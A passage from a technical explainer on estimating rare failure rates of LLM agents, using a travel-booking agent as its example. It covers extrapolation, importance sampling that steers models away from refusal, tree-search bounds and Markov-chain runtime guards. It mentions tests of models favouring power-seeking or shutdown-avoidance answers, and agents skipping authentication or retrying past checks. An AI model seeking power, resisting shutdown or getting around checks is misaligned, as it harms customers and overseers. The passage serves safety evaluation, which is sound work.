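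Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to even their extreme target takes only 16 days. Software agents are often closer to this case than to flight control. The travel agent gets a request about every 32 seconds, and the company can simulate thousands at once, so its main constraint is money. At an assumed 20 cents a run, it would cost $60,000 to support a failure rate limit of 1 in 100,000, $6 million to support the separate limit of 1 in 10 million for severe events, and $600 million to support 1 in a billion. The $6 million cost is a reason to estimate severe failures by other methods.

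In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much failure-free operation someone can feasibly observe. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He worries that they will miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

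Some engineers go further and reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Others cite the same infeasibility to defend certification without such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. If testing can't justify much confidence in a flight-control system before it enters service, they think a calculation that shows this is useful, and the public can then decide whether to accept the risk.

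They also observe that once a company can afford millions of simulated runs, the weakest part of its case may be the simulator or the judge. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the travel company's simulated booking system fails to record some type of cancellation. The company can't remove that doubt by running 300 million tests instead of 300,000.

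## Estimating failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests

With ordinary testing, the travel company would need about 30 million clean runs, at a cost of $6 million, to support its limit on severe events. A cheaper method has to get more information from each run than whether the result was harmful. Most such methods use the probabilities that a language model calculates as it writes. A model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Someone with access to these probabilities may find that a particular harmful response would occur once in ten million attempts, without waiting for it to happen.

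A failure can be rare because the request is unusual or because the response is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how many unusual responses an ordinary test can miss. They put 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

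Extrapolation estimates the risk from unusual requests. Importance sampling estimates the risk of unusual responses to a single request, and tree search bounds that risk.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

The *elicitation probability* of a request is the probability that the model's response to it will show a given behaviour. A request that has never led to harm might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion, and an ordinary test records both as clean. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference to forecast how risky the worst request will be in a much larger deployment. Their method has five steps:

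1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all requests that would score above each. For the highest of 1,000 scores, S is about 1 in 1,000. For the tenth highest, it is about 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: log S = aψ + b.
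5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of requests the model will get in use. The line gives a score of −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability. (The paper prints the wrong sign before b.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and a Gumbel tail gives a straight line in step 4. Jones and colleagues assume without proof that elicitation scores behave this way. They draw an analogy with how regularly a model's predictions improve with more training, and check the forecasts against data.

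Suppose the travel company measures 1,000 requests, and the line passes through an elicitation probability of 1 in a million for the tenth-riskiest request and 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest. Then each time the number of requests grows tenfold, the highest elicitation probability rises to its square root.

| Number of requests | Forecast for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.1% |
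| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 42% |

If the company ran each of its 1,000 test requests once, it would have a more than 99% chance of finding no failures. Yet averaging over the whole line gives a failure rate of about 15 in a million, or 15 harmful events a year, which is more than the ten the company tolerates. About 95% of those 15 events would come from the riskiest 0.1% of requests.

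Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. They used Anthropic models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

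So the result is an estimate, not an upper bound. A valid 95% upper bound is too low at most 5% of the time, but this forecast was too low in about a third of cases. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The average gap between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points, so many of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, where a thousandfold error makes little practical difference.

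To save computing, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, so they did not count the same dangerous information worded differently. In a smaller and more realistic test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which some later request had an elicitation probability above 50% even though no test request did.

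In a test closer to the concerns of someone deploying an agent, they also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions that a company writes for its model, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no test prompt had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecast of that answer's probability under the worst prompt was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model that picks the bad answer in a quiz may not act on it when it has tools.

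### When the line bends

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, for instance because attackers adapt to the model. They also did not forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of the test set, since checking a forecast for a billion requests would have cost too much.

The forecast can be wrong even if the test requests and the deployed agent's requests come from the same distribution. Suppose one request in 50,000 comes from a tour leader changing a group booking, and the agent nearly always responds by cancelling the wrong traveller. A random sample of 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of including such a request, but a year's million tasks would include about 20. Without one in the sample, the line through the top ten scores would fit the other requests well but give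 no sign of the group-booking failures.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate three sources of error in the forecast. Random noise in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the true tail curves instead of following a line, the forecast can err either way. If the test set lacks a rare kind of dangerous request, the forecast tends to be too low. They also tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset, scoring each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven language models. In one of the worse examples, with prompts split at random into 250 for testing and 2,050 for deployment, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

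A better forecasting method cannot fix this if scores on common requests carry little information about scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They repeatedly split the training requests into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to reduce the error when the test set is used to forecast results on the deployment set. A safeguard stops the model from improving the forecast by becoming riskier. This method cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for a simple non-language agent avoiding traps on a grid. The company would still need examples of group bookings during training, though it could collect far more requests for that purpose than it can practically test after every update.

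### Sampling from a less safe model

In the travel company's example, the tenth-riskiest request has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million. Measuring this by repetition would take several million runs of that one request. Importance sampling can reduce the number greatly. The tester samples from a different model that fails more often, called the *proposal*, and corrects for the difference. Each harmful response from the proposal gets a weight:

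weight = probability of the response under the tested model ÷ its probability under the proposal

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

Suppose the travel agent wrongly cancels a booking in one of every 10,000 responses to a certain request, always with the same command, and the proposal produces that command 1 time in 10. Each wrong cancellation sampled from the proposal then has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1, or 0.001. In 500 samples from the proposal, the tester would see about 50 wrong cancellations, whose weights add up to 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the agent itself, the tester would see no wrong cancellations 95% of the time.

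Angell and colleagues made their proposals by *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. They averaged these signals over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction made the model refuse less often. A proposal that differs too much from the tested model produces very uneven weights, so they also blended the two models' token probabilities, or let the proposal write only the first few tokens and the tested model write the rest. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the best combination.

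This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to reach the same accuracy. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They checked their results against 10,000 direct samples per request, but at that probability, 10,000 samples would contain only about one harmful response, so the comparison is rough. They left out requests whose direct samples contained no harmful responses. Some of their estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, are far too low for 10,000 direct samples to confirm.

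Importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value, but a single estimate can still be far off. Suppose the travel agent has two ways of wrongly cancelling a booking, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000. It may treat a vague remark as consent, or it may confuse two bookings. A proposal steered to ignore consent produces the first failure 10% of the time but the second only 1 time in 100,000. In 199 out of 200 batches of 500 samples, no confused booking appears, and the estimate is close to 5 in 100,000, half the true total. In the remaining batch, one confused booking appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate jumps to about 1%, 100 times the true total. A company that runs one batch will therefore almost certainly get an answer that is too low, with nothing in the batch to reveal the problem.

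Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method creates the proposal by altering the model's weights. It pushes the proposal towards the rare event, but holds it closer to the original model when the importance weights become uneven. Unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, it doesn't need examples of the failure to start from, and finding those can be the hardest part.

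Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, down to 1 in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the computation used to train the proposal. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth. But the events were simple, such as the appearance of particular tokens, and the models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, both tiny by current standards.

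### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Other methods keep the original model and concentrate sampling where failures are more likely. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shifts sampling towards partial responses that seem more likely to lead to failure. A related technique splits a rare event into stages. If one run in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on for six stages, the final event has a probability of 1 in a million. A tester who starts 1,000 runs at each stage can estimate all six fractions from 6,000 partial runs, whereas direct sampling would need millions of full runs.

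This requires a measure of how close a clean run came to failing. Yang and colleagues point out that many agent failures have no such natural measure, because an agent either deleted the important data or didn't. *SCARCE* (2026) learns one from a model's internal signals and uses it to estimate how often users will get past the model's safety rules when a given fraction of them are attackers. For the travel company, that fraction matters as much as the agent's weakness. If 1 customer in 10,000 is a fraudster and 5% of fraudsters succeed, fraud alone causes five harmful events a year, and twice as many fraudsters would cause ten.

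Approximations can also distort the estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a staged method to a model's internal signals after transforming them so that they are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated signals can still depend on one another, and extreme values can still dominate them. This mostly made rare events look more common than they were. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but this tendency is not a guarantee. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which makes small changes to a response and favours those that raise its score. When Yang and colleagues tried this on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it never found one.

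All these methods give estimates. Repeating a method shows how much its estimates vary, but if every repetition misses the same route to failure, the estimates will agree and still be too low.

### Bounding the tree of possible responses

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The first branches are the possible first tokens, each of which splits into the possible second tokens, and so on until the response ends. The model gives each branch a probability. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful responses would give the exact probability of harm, but there are too many responses to list. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, there are about 10^47 sequences of only ten tokens.

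Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, get bounds by exploring only part of the tree. Their program repeatedly picks the most probable branch that it has not settled. If the response is complete, the judge classifies it. Otherwise, the program runs the model once to get the probabilities of all the possible next tokens. At any point,

lower bound on harm = total probability of the responses found to be harmful

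upper bound on harm = 1 − total probability of the responses found to be safe

The difference between the two is the probability of everything still unexplored, which might turn out to be all safe or all harmful. (Wadhwa and colleagues state their bounds for the probability that a response is acceptable, so theirs are the other way round.)

This example uses a tree small enough to work through by hand. A customer asks what she would get back if she cancelled, and the travel agent responds with a short list of commands, which the booking system carries out once the list is complete. A list is harmful if it contains "cancel". The first command is "quote" with probability 90%, "search" with 8% and "cancel" with 2%. After "quote", the list ends with probability 95%, continues with "search" with 4% and continues with "cancel" with 1%. If the first command is "search", the list then ends with probability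 90% and continues with "cancel" with 10%.

| What the program has explored | Found harmful | Found safe | Unexplored | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% to 100% |
| The first command | 2% | 0% | 98% | 2% to 100% |
| What follows "quote" | 2.9% | 85.5% | 11.6% | 2.9% to 14.5% |
| What follows "search" | 3.7% | 92.7% | 3.6% | 3.7% to 7.3% |

In the third row, "quote" and then "cancel" adds 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%, to the harmful total, and "quote" followed by the end of the list adds 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, to the safe total. In the last row, "search" and then "cancel" adds another 0.8% to the harmful total. The unexplored 3.6% consists of lists that start with "quote" and then "search". After three runs of the model, the probability of harm must lie between 3.7% and 7.3%. These bounds have no confidence level because the program drew no random samples.

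In the table, a list counts as harmful as soon as "cancel" appears, since no later command can remove it. This shortcut isn't valid for every judge. A response might repeat a dangerous claim and then refute it, so a judge of whole responses would need the complete response before scoring it.

### How tight the bounds are in practice

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program of this type can settle every branch above a given probability with fewer model runs. They tested five open models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, for leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts that combined a request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They called a prompt "risky" if the probability of harm was provably above 10%, "safe" if it was provably no more than 10%, and "open" if the bounds couldn't settle the question.

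The program certified Gemma-3-12B as risky on 281 prompts for toxic text and safe on one, leaving 18 undecided. For insecure code, it certified Qwen3-4B as risky on 103 prompts and safe on 54, leaving 143 undecided. Verifying a prompt took about two minutes on either task. On the toxicity task, the program certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling, but that method also had to reach certainty, by adding up the probabilities of the different responses it drew. A company that accepts 95% confidence could use about ten ordinary samples to show that a prompt with a 70% chance of harm exceeds the 10% limit.

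These failures are common, and the bounds are much too loose for rare ones. On insecure code, Qwen3-4B's upper and lower bounds were 39 percentage points apart on average when the program explored every branch with a probability above 1%. Exploring every branch above 0.01% narrowed the gap only to 15 points and required running the model 28 times as often. At that rate, narrowing the gap to 1 in 100,000 would require running the model more than a billion billion times. This projection is crude, but the travel company clearly can't get its upper bound this way, even for responses as short as those in this test, which were at most 32 tokens long.

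Much of the difficulty comes from the many ways a model can respond harmlessly. In a separate test, 301 chains of reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. The program could certify the answer that followed as safe for only one of them. A refusal can take so many forms that each has a tiny probability, and the program has to examine a very large number before their total comes close to 100%. Harmful responses vary too, but a lower bound on their total probability can be useful after the program has found only a few.

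### What a lower bound can refute

Nazeri and colleagues search directly for harmful responses, which gives a lower bound on the probability of harm but no upper bound. They use a direction in the model's internal signals, like the one that Angell and colleagues remove, to recognise half-written responses that seem likely to become harmful. Their program extends those that also have a high probability, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. Because it counts only responses that the judge has confirmed as harmful, a direction that is a poor guide lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

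In one test, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive and let random sampling and the search each generate about 1,000 tokens. Random sampling found no harmful response, which gave a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of zero to 5.2% for the probability of one. The search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million. Together, these results leave an upper bound more than 100,000 times the lower bound. For a similar request to Phi-4, the search's lower bound was about 2 in 100 trillion.

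A lower bound can refute a safety claim but can't support one. If a developer had claimed that Llama 3.2 3B would answer that request harmfully less than once in 10 million times, the bound of 4 in 10 million would show that the claim was false. The bound would be consistent with a claim of less than once in 100,000 times, but it wouldn't support that claim, since the true probability could still be 1%. A program that stopped before finding any harmful answers would report a lower bound of zero, which is valid for any model, however dangerous.

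In the travel agent's small tree, a claim that the agent cancels in fewer than 1% of its responses to this customer is disproved as soon as the program has explored the first command. A claim of fewer than 10% holds, because the final upper bound is 7.3%. The bounds can't settle a claim of fewer than 5% until the program explores further.

Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented the search by Nazeri and colleagues and compared it with their own method on 50 prompts per task. On toxic text, the search certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while their method certified 47. The search could not certify any prompt as safe, for any model or task. However, the comparison used prompts with a high risk of harm, and a search that directly targets harmful responses may do better when those responses are rare.

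### One prompt and one judge

A bound on the probability of a harmful response to one prompt doesn't carry over to another, even if both ask the same thing. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times without trying to trick the tested model. When one request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about 1 in a million. For a rewording that asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", it was 19%.

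To cover many prompts, the tester has to sample them, so the statistical limits of ordinary tests apply again. Wadhwa and colleagues treated their 300 prompts per task as a random sample from a larger set. They found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the larger set for the email-leaking task was risky for every model. By the same calculation, even if all 300 prompts had been certifiably safe, up to 1% of the others might not have been.

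Estimates for single requests can also help forecast the risk of new ones. Importance sampling supplies the elicitation probabilities that took Jones and colleagues a lot of computation to measure, and the line extends them to untested requests. Angell and colleagues tried something similar, using 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst risk among the rest, and their predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question probably appeared in both parts, and predicting the risk of entirely new questions is harder. They also used the observed distribution of risks without extending it, so their formula assigns zero probability to a request riskier than any in the test.

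The bounds depend just as much on the judge. Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. One response that met this test listed the explosive, under another name, as an ingredient of itself. Wadhwa and colleagues used a program to score toxicity and counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. In an earlier test with Llama-3.1-8B, raising that threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts classed as risky from 243 to 201 out of 318.

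### From a single response to an agent's run

An agent's run includes content that the model doesn't write, such as the customer's replies to the travel agent and the data from the booking system. A tree of whole runs would need a branch for everything the customer might say, with a probability for each, and the model under test can't supply those probabilities.

Importance sampling copes with this better. Angell and colleagues propose using a simulated customer, who follows the same rules whether the tested model or the proposal is answering. The probabilities of the customer's messages then cancel out, and the weight of a run depends only on what the models wrote:

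weight of a run = weight of turn 1 × weight of turn 2 × … × weight of the last turn

They have not tested this on conversations or agents. Multiplication also compounds small differences over a long run, as Yang and colleagues warn. If the proposal makes each token in a harmful run only 2% more likely than the tested model does, the run's weight after 1,000 tokens is about 1 in 400 million. Another harmful run, on which the two models agree more closely, might have a weight near 1 and outweigh millions of runs like the first.

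Importance sampling deliberately uses a less safe agent, so it causes many failures during the test, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly for this reason. A less safe agent that cancels bookings without consent, for example, must have access only to a simulated booking system.

Tree search may be more useful for one decision than for a whole run. The company could freeze a conversation just before the agent chooses its next command, treat everything so far as the prompt, and bound the probability that the command is "cancel". Commands are short and have few harmless variants. The nearest evidence is the email test by Wadhwa and colleagues, where responses were at most 16 tokens long. The program ran the model only 15 to 26 times per prompt, and the average gap between the bounds was between 0.4 and 4.3 percentage points. That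 is far narrower than for code, but still about 400 to 4,300 times too wide for a limit of 1 in 100,000. If the agent reasons before it acts, the company would also have to sample many chains of reasoning and bound the probability of "cancel" after each.

Tree search needs the model's next-token probabilities, and the methods of Angell, Yang and Nazeri and their colleagues need access to the model's weights. A company that rents a model usually gets only its text, or the probabilities of a few leading tokens, so it may not be able to use these methods itself. It could still extrapolate from repeated runs if its riskiest requests fail often enough to measure. To estimate rarer failures, it would have to ask the model's developer to run the analysis on the company's own prompts and tools.

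## Modelling the agent's behaviour and enforcing rules on its actions

A run of the travel agent may contain thousands of tokens, but very few of them affect whether the agent checks a customer's identity before opening her booking. To study this question, a tester can reduce each run to a short sequence of situations, such as "not yet authenticated" and "booking open". A model built from these sequences omits nearly everything the agent wrote, but it is small enough to solve exactly, which isn't feasible for a tree of all the agent's possible runs.

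### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

A *Markov chain* consists of states and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The next state depends only on the current one, not on what happened earlier. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build such chains from records of an agent's runs. (The system's original name was Pro2Guard.)

The method starts with a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. Each combination of answers that can occur is a state, so three facts give at most eight states. Each recorded run then becomes a sequence of states, and the moves between states are counted. In the paper's example, a household agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or 17%.

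Simple counting gives a probability of zero to any move absent from the records. To avoid this, the researchers add one imaginary observation of every move they consider possible. If a state has two possible exits and the agent took the same one on all 30 visits, the other exit gets a probability of 1/32, or 3%. With so few visits, that figure reflects the method more than the agent's behaviour. Moves that the engineers have declared impossible stay at zero, so if they wrongly rule out a move that leads to harm, the model omits that route entirely.

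Suppose the travel company's records give this chain:

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Customer authenticated | 98% |
| Start | Authentication skipped | 2% |
| Authentication skipped | Booking open without authentication | 10% |
| Authentication skipped | Stopped by a check | 90% |
| Stopped by a check | Start | 50% |
| Stopped by a check | Handed to staff | 50% |

### What a model checker computes

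The company's requirement is that the probability of reaching data without authentication is below 0.01. *Probabilistic temporal logic* is a notation for such statements about what happens in what order and how likely it is. In the version called PCTL, the requirement is

P<0.01 [ ¬authenticated U data ]

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The part in brackets describes a run in which the customer remains unauthenticated until the agent reaches her data.

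A *model checker* is a program that works out whether a model meets a requirement like this. It writes one equation for each state. The probability of harm from a state is the average of the probabilities from the states that can follow it, weighted by how likely each move is. The probability is 1 once the booking is open without authentication, and 0 once the customer has authenticated or staff have taken over. If x is the probability from the start, then

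x = 0.02 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 × x)

x = 0.002 / 0.991 = 0.202%

The chain therefore meets the requirement, but it would still produce about 2,018 unauthorised accesses in a million tasks. Restarts account for only 18 of them. The limit of 0.01 is loose because it would permit almost 10,000 a year. Programs such as PRISM and Storm solve the same kind of equations for much larger chains.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

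The solution is exact for the chain, but the probabilities in the chain are estimates. Suppose the 2% skip rate comes from 20 skips in 1,000 attempts. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is 2.9%. Since x rises with the skip rate, putting 2.9% into the equation gives an upper bound of 0.29% on the probability of unauthorised access. This assumes that the other probabilities are exactly right.

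If those come from the same records, there is little evidence for them. The check stopped 18 of the 20 attempts, and nine of those 18 started again, so the 1,000 attempts belong to 991 tasks. Two of these tasks ended in unauthorised access, and 2/991 is exactly the answer the equation gave. The figures match because a chain fitted to complete runs from the same starting state, without imaginary observations, always reproduces the share of runs that ended in harm. The company could have skipped the model and applied the Clopper–Pearson method to two failures in 991 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 0.63%.

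The model becomes useful when the company can measure its parts separately. Suppose engineers make 1,000 deliberate attempts to open a booking without authentication, and the check stops 900. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error for each rate, the agent skips authentication in at most 3.07% of attempts and the check misses at most 12.0% of skips. Even if every stopped attempt starts again, the bound on unauthorised access is 0.38%. This is tighter than 0.63% because it uses 1,000 trials of the check instead of 20. The bound holds only if the deliberate attempts are at least as hard to stop as the agent's own.

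### AgentGuard and the worst choice

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, uses a *Markov decision process*, which separates an agent's choices from the chance events that follow them. A model checker can then find the highest probability of an outcome under any pattern of choices. If the travel agent chose to skip authentication every time, the equation would become

x = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 × x

and x would be 18%. That is far too high to accept. However, it doesn't depend on the 2%, so it would still hold if a model update changed how often the agent skips authentication, as long as the check and the restarts worked as before. The gap between 0.2% and 18% is the part of the company's safety that depends on the agent's usual behaviour.

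AgentGuard records an agent's actions as it works, uses them to update a model of its behaviour, and regularly runs Storm on that model. Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, it might search the code 75% of the time and look for similar function calls 25% of the time. The paper proposes using the maximum probability of success to predict whether a repair will work. However, that figure assumes the agent makes the best available choice at every step, so it is only an upper bound on the agent's chance of success. The paper is a proof of concept and reports no safety results, and developers have to define the model's states by hand.

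### ProbGuard's warnings

ProbGuard uses its chain to intervene before harm occurs. Suppose a household agent turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel. Neither action breaks a rule, but the risk grows the longer the agent is away. At each step, ProbGuard estimates the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

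Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini in simulated household tasks.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved much more of the agent's usefulness than stopping it did, but one run in seven was still unsafe. With the strictest stopping rule, at least 87% of runs were safe but did not complete the task.

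They also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator, whose software is not a language model. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. At a threshold of 30%, its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and it raised no false alarms on safe drives. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 70%, but this lead time is of little use because ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario at that threshold.

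Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. For household tasks, they calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to show, at 95% confidence, that the estimated probability of staying safe is within ten percentage points of the true one. They say they were testing whether the warnings are useful, not certifying the chains. But ten percentage points is ten times the travel company's limit of 1%, so even a chain certified to that margin couldn't show that its agent met the requirement.

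Cars were harder to model because the simulated car stayed in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps, and small errors in the probability of leaving a state can add up over thousands of steps. The strongest guarantee would have needed an impractical number of runs, so the researchers dropped the imaginary observations for cars and accepted a narrower guarantee.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

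Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, has developers write an agent's rules in a file that a program checks at every step. The agent must never break a *hard* rule, such as a ban on leaking personal data. It may briefly break a *soft* rule, such as one about tone, if it recovers soon enough. An agent meets the contract's (p, δ, k) standard over a session of a given length if both of these hold:

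- With probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Both conditions translate into PCTL, so a model checker could test them on a chain. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses. At 0.99, an agent could break a hard rule in 10,000 of every million tasks. The travel company's limit of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to a p of 0.99999.

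The case for allowing recovery comes from a short calculation. An agent that obeys the rules with 99% probability at each step has only a 37% chance of obeying them for 100 steps. If it recovers from 95% of violations, the chance that it recovers from every violation is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%

However, the two percentages measure different things. The agent breaks rules just as often in both cases, and recovery can't give a customer back a seat that the airline has already resold.

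Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions to test a financial adviser's contract. In the main comparison, each of seven models had 30 sessions with the contract and 30 without it. Average compliance with hard rules was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without. The improvement was statistically significant for only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. These percentages are the average share of hard rules obeyed, whereas p is the probability that a session has no breach. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% under the contract but averaged 1.93 hard violations per session.

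The results for soft rules are harder to interpret. Sessions under the contract averaged 6.15 soft violations, compared with 0.10 in the others. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", meaning that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. But the 0.10 came from replaying the other sessions through the same checking program, which should have found the violations if there had been about six per session. Either the contract made the agents' behaviour worse or the two measurements were not comparable. By default, the program also reports soft violations without correcting them, so developers have to write the corrections themselves.

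Bhardwaj also measures *drift*, a score from 0 to 1 for how far an agent has moved from compliant behaviour, based on broken rules and changes in the mix of actions. In the mathematical model, drift builds up at rate α, corrections reduce it at rate γ, and its long-run average is α/γ. The theorem therefore puts average drift below 1 whenever γ is larger than α, but this adds little because the score cannot exceed 1 anyway. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.08 for eight turns and then rose to 0.17 by the last turn. Bhardwaj takes the results as support for the model, but the sessions ended too early to show whether drift would level off.

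### What the states leave out

All these methods depend on the choice of states. Suppose the travel company's states record whether the customer has authenticated, but not whose booking is open. If a customer authenticates and the agent then opens another customer's booking, the chain counts the run as safe. More runs would make the estimate more precise without revealing the problem. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee covers sampling error but not a poor choice of states.

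A chain can also misjudge risk when its states leave out relevant history. The travel company's chain uses the same start state for first attempts and restarts. Suppose the agent skips authentication in 2% of first attempts but in 80% of restarts, perhaps because the customer still can't find her booking reference. A chain fitted to complete runs would still give the correct overall risk, which is now 0.31%. But it would also give 0.31% for a task that has just restarted, when the true risk is 12.5%, or 40 times as high. ProbGuard relies on such mid-run estimates, so it could fail to intervene when intervention is most needed.

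Giving restarts their own state fixes this. However, each extra yes-or-no fact the model tracks can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each. The company's records contain only nine restarts. Even if the agent had authenticated the customer in all nine, the 95% upper bound on its skip rate after a restart would be 28%.

Like test results, these estimates go out of date when the model or the mix of tasks changes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that a certificate of reliability for one arrangement of agents doesn't carry over to another.

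### Making an action impossible

A check that stops 90% of attempts offers little protection against a persistent agent. If the travel agent always skipped authentication and always tried again after a stop, its probability x of eventually getting past the check would satisfy x = 0.1 + 0.9x, which gives x = 1. If the check stopped every attempt, the probability would be 0 no matter how often the agent tried.

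Ordinary code can provide such a check when the rule is exact. Hong and colleagues, who found that most agent benchmarks contain no verifiable requirements, also studied six mechanisms for enforcing the requirements that do exist, shown here with examples for the travel agent.

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking a tool call | Cancel a booking only if it belongs to this customer |
| Restricting the format | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message |
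| Enforcing an order | Block every other tool until authentication succeeds |
| Tracking information | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |
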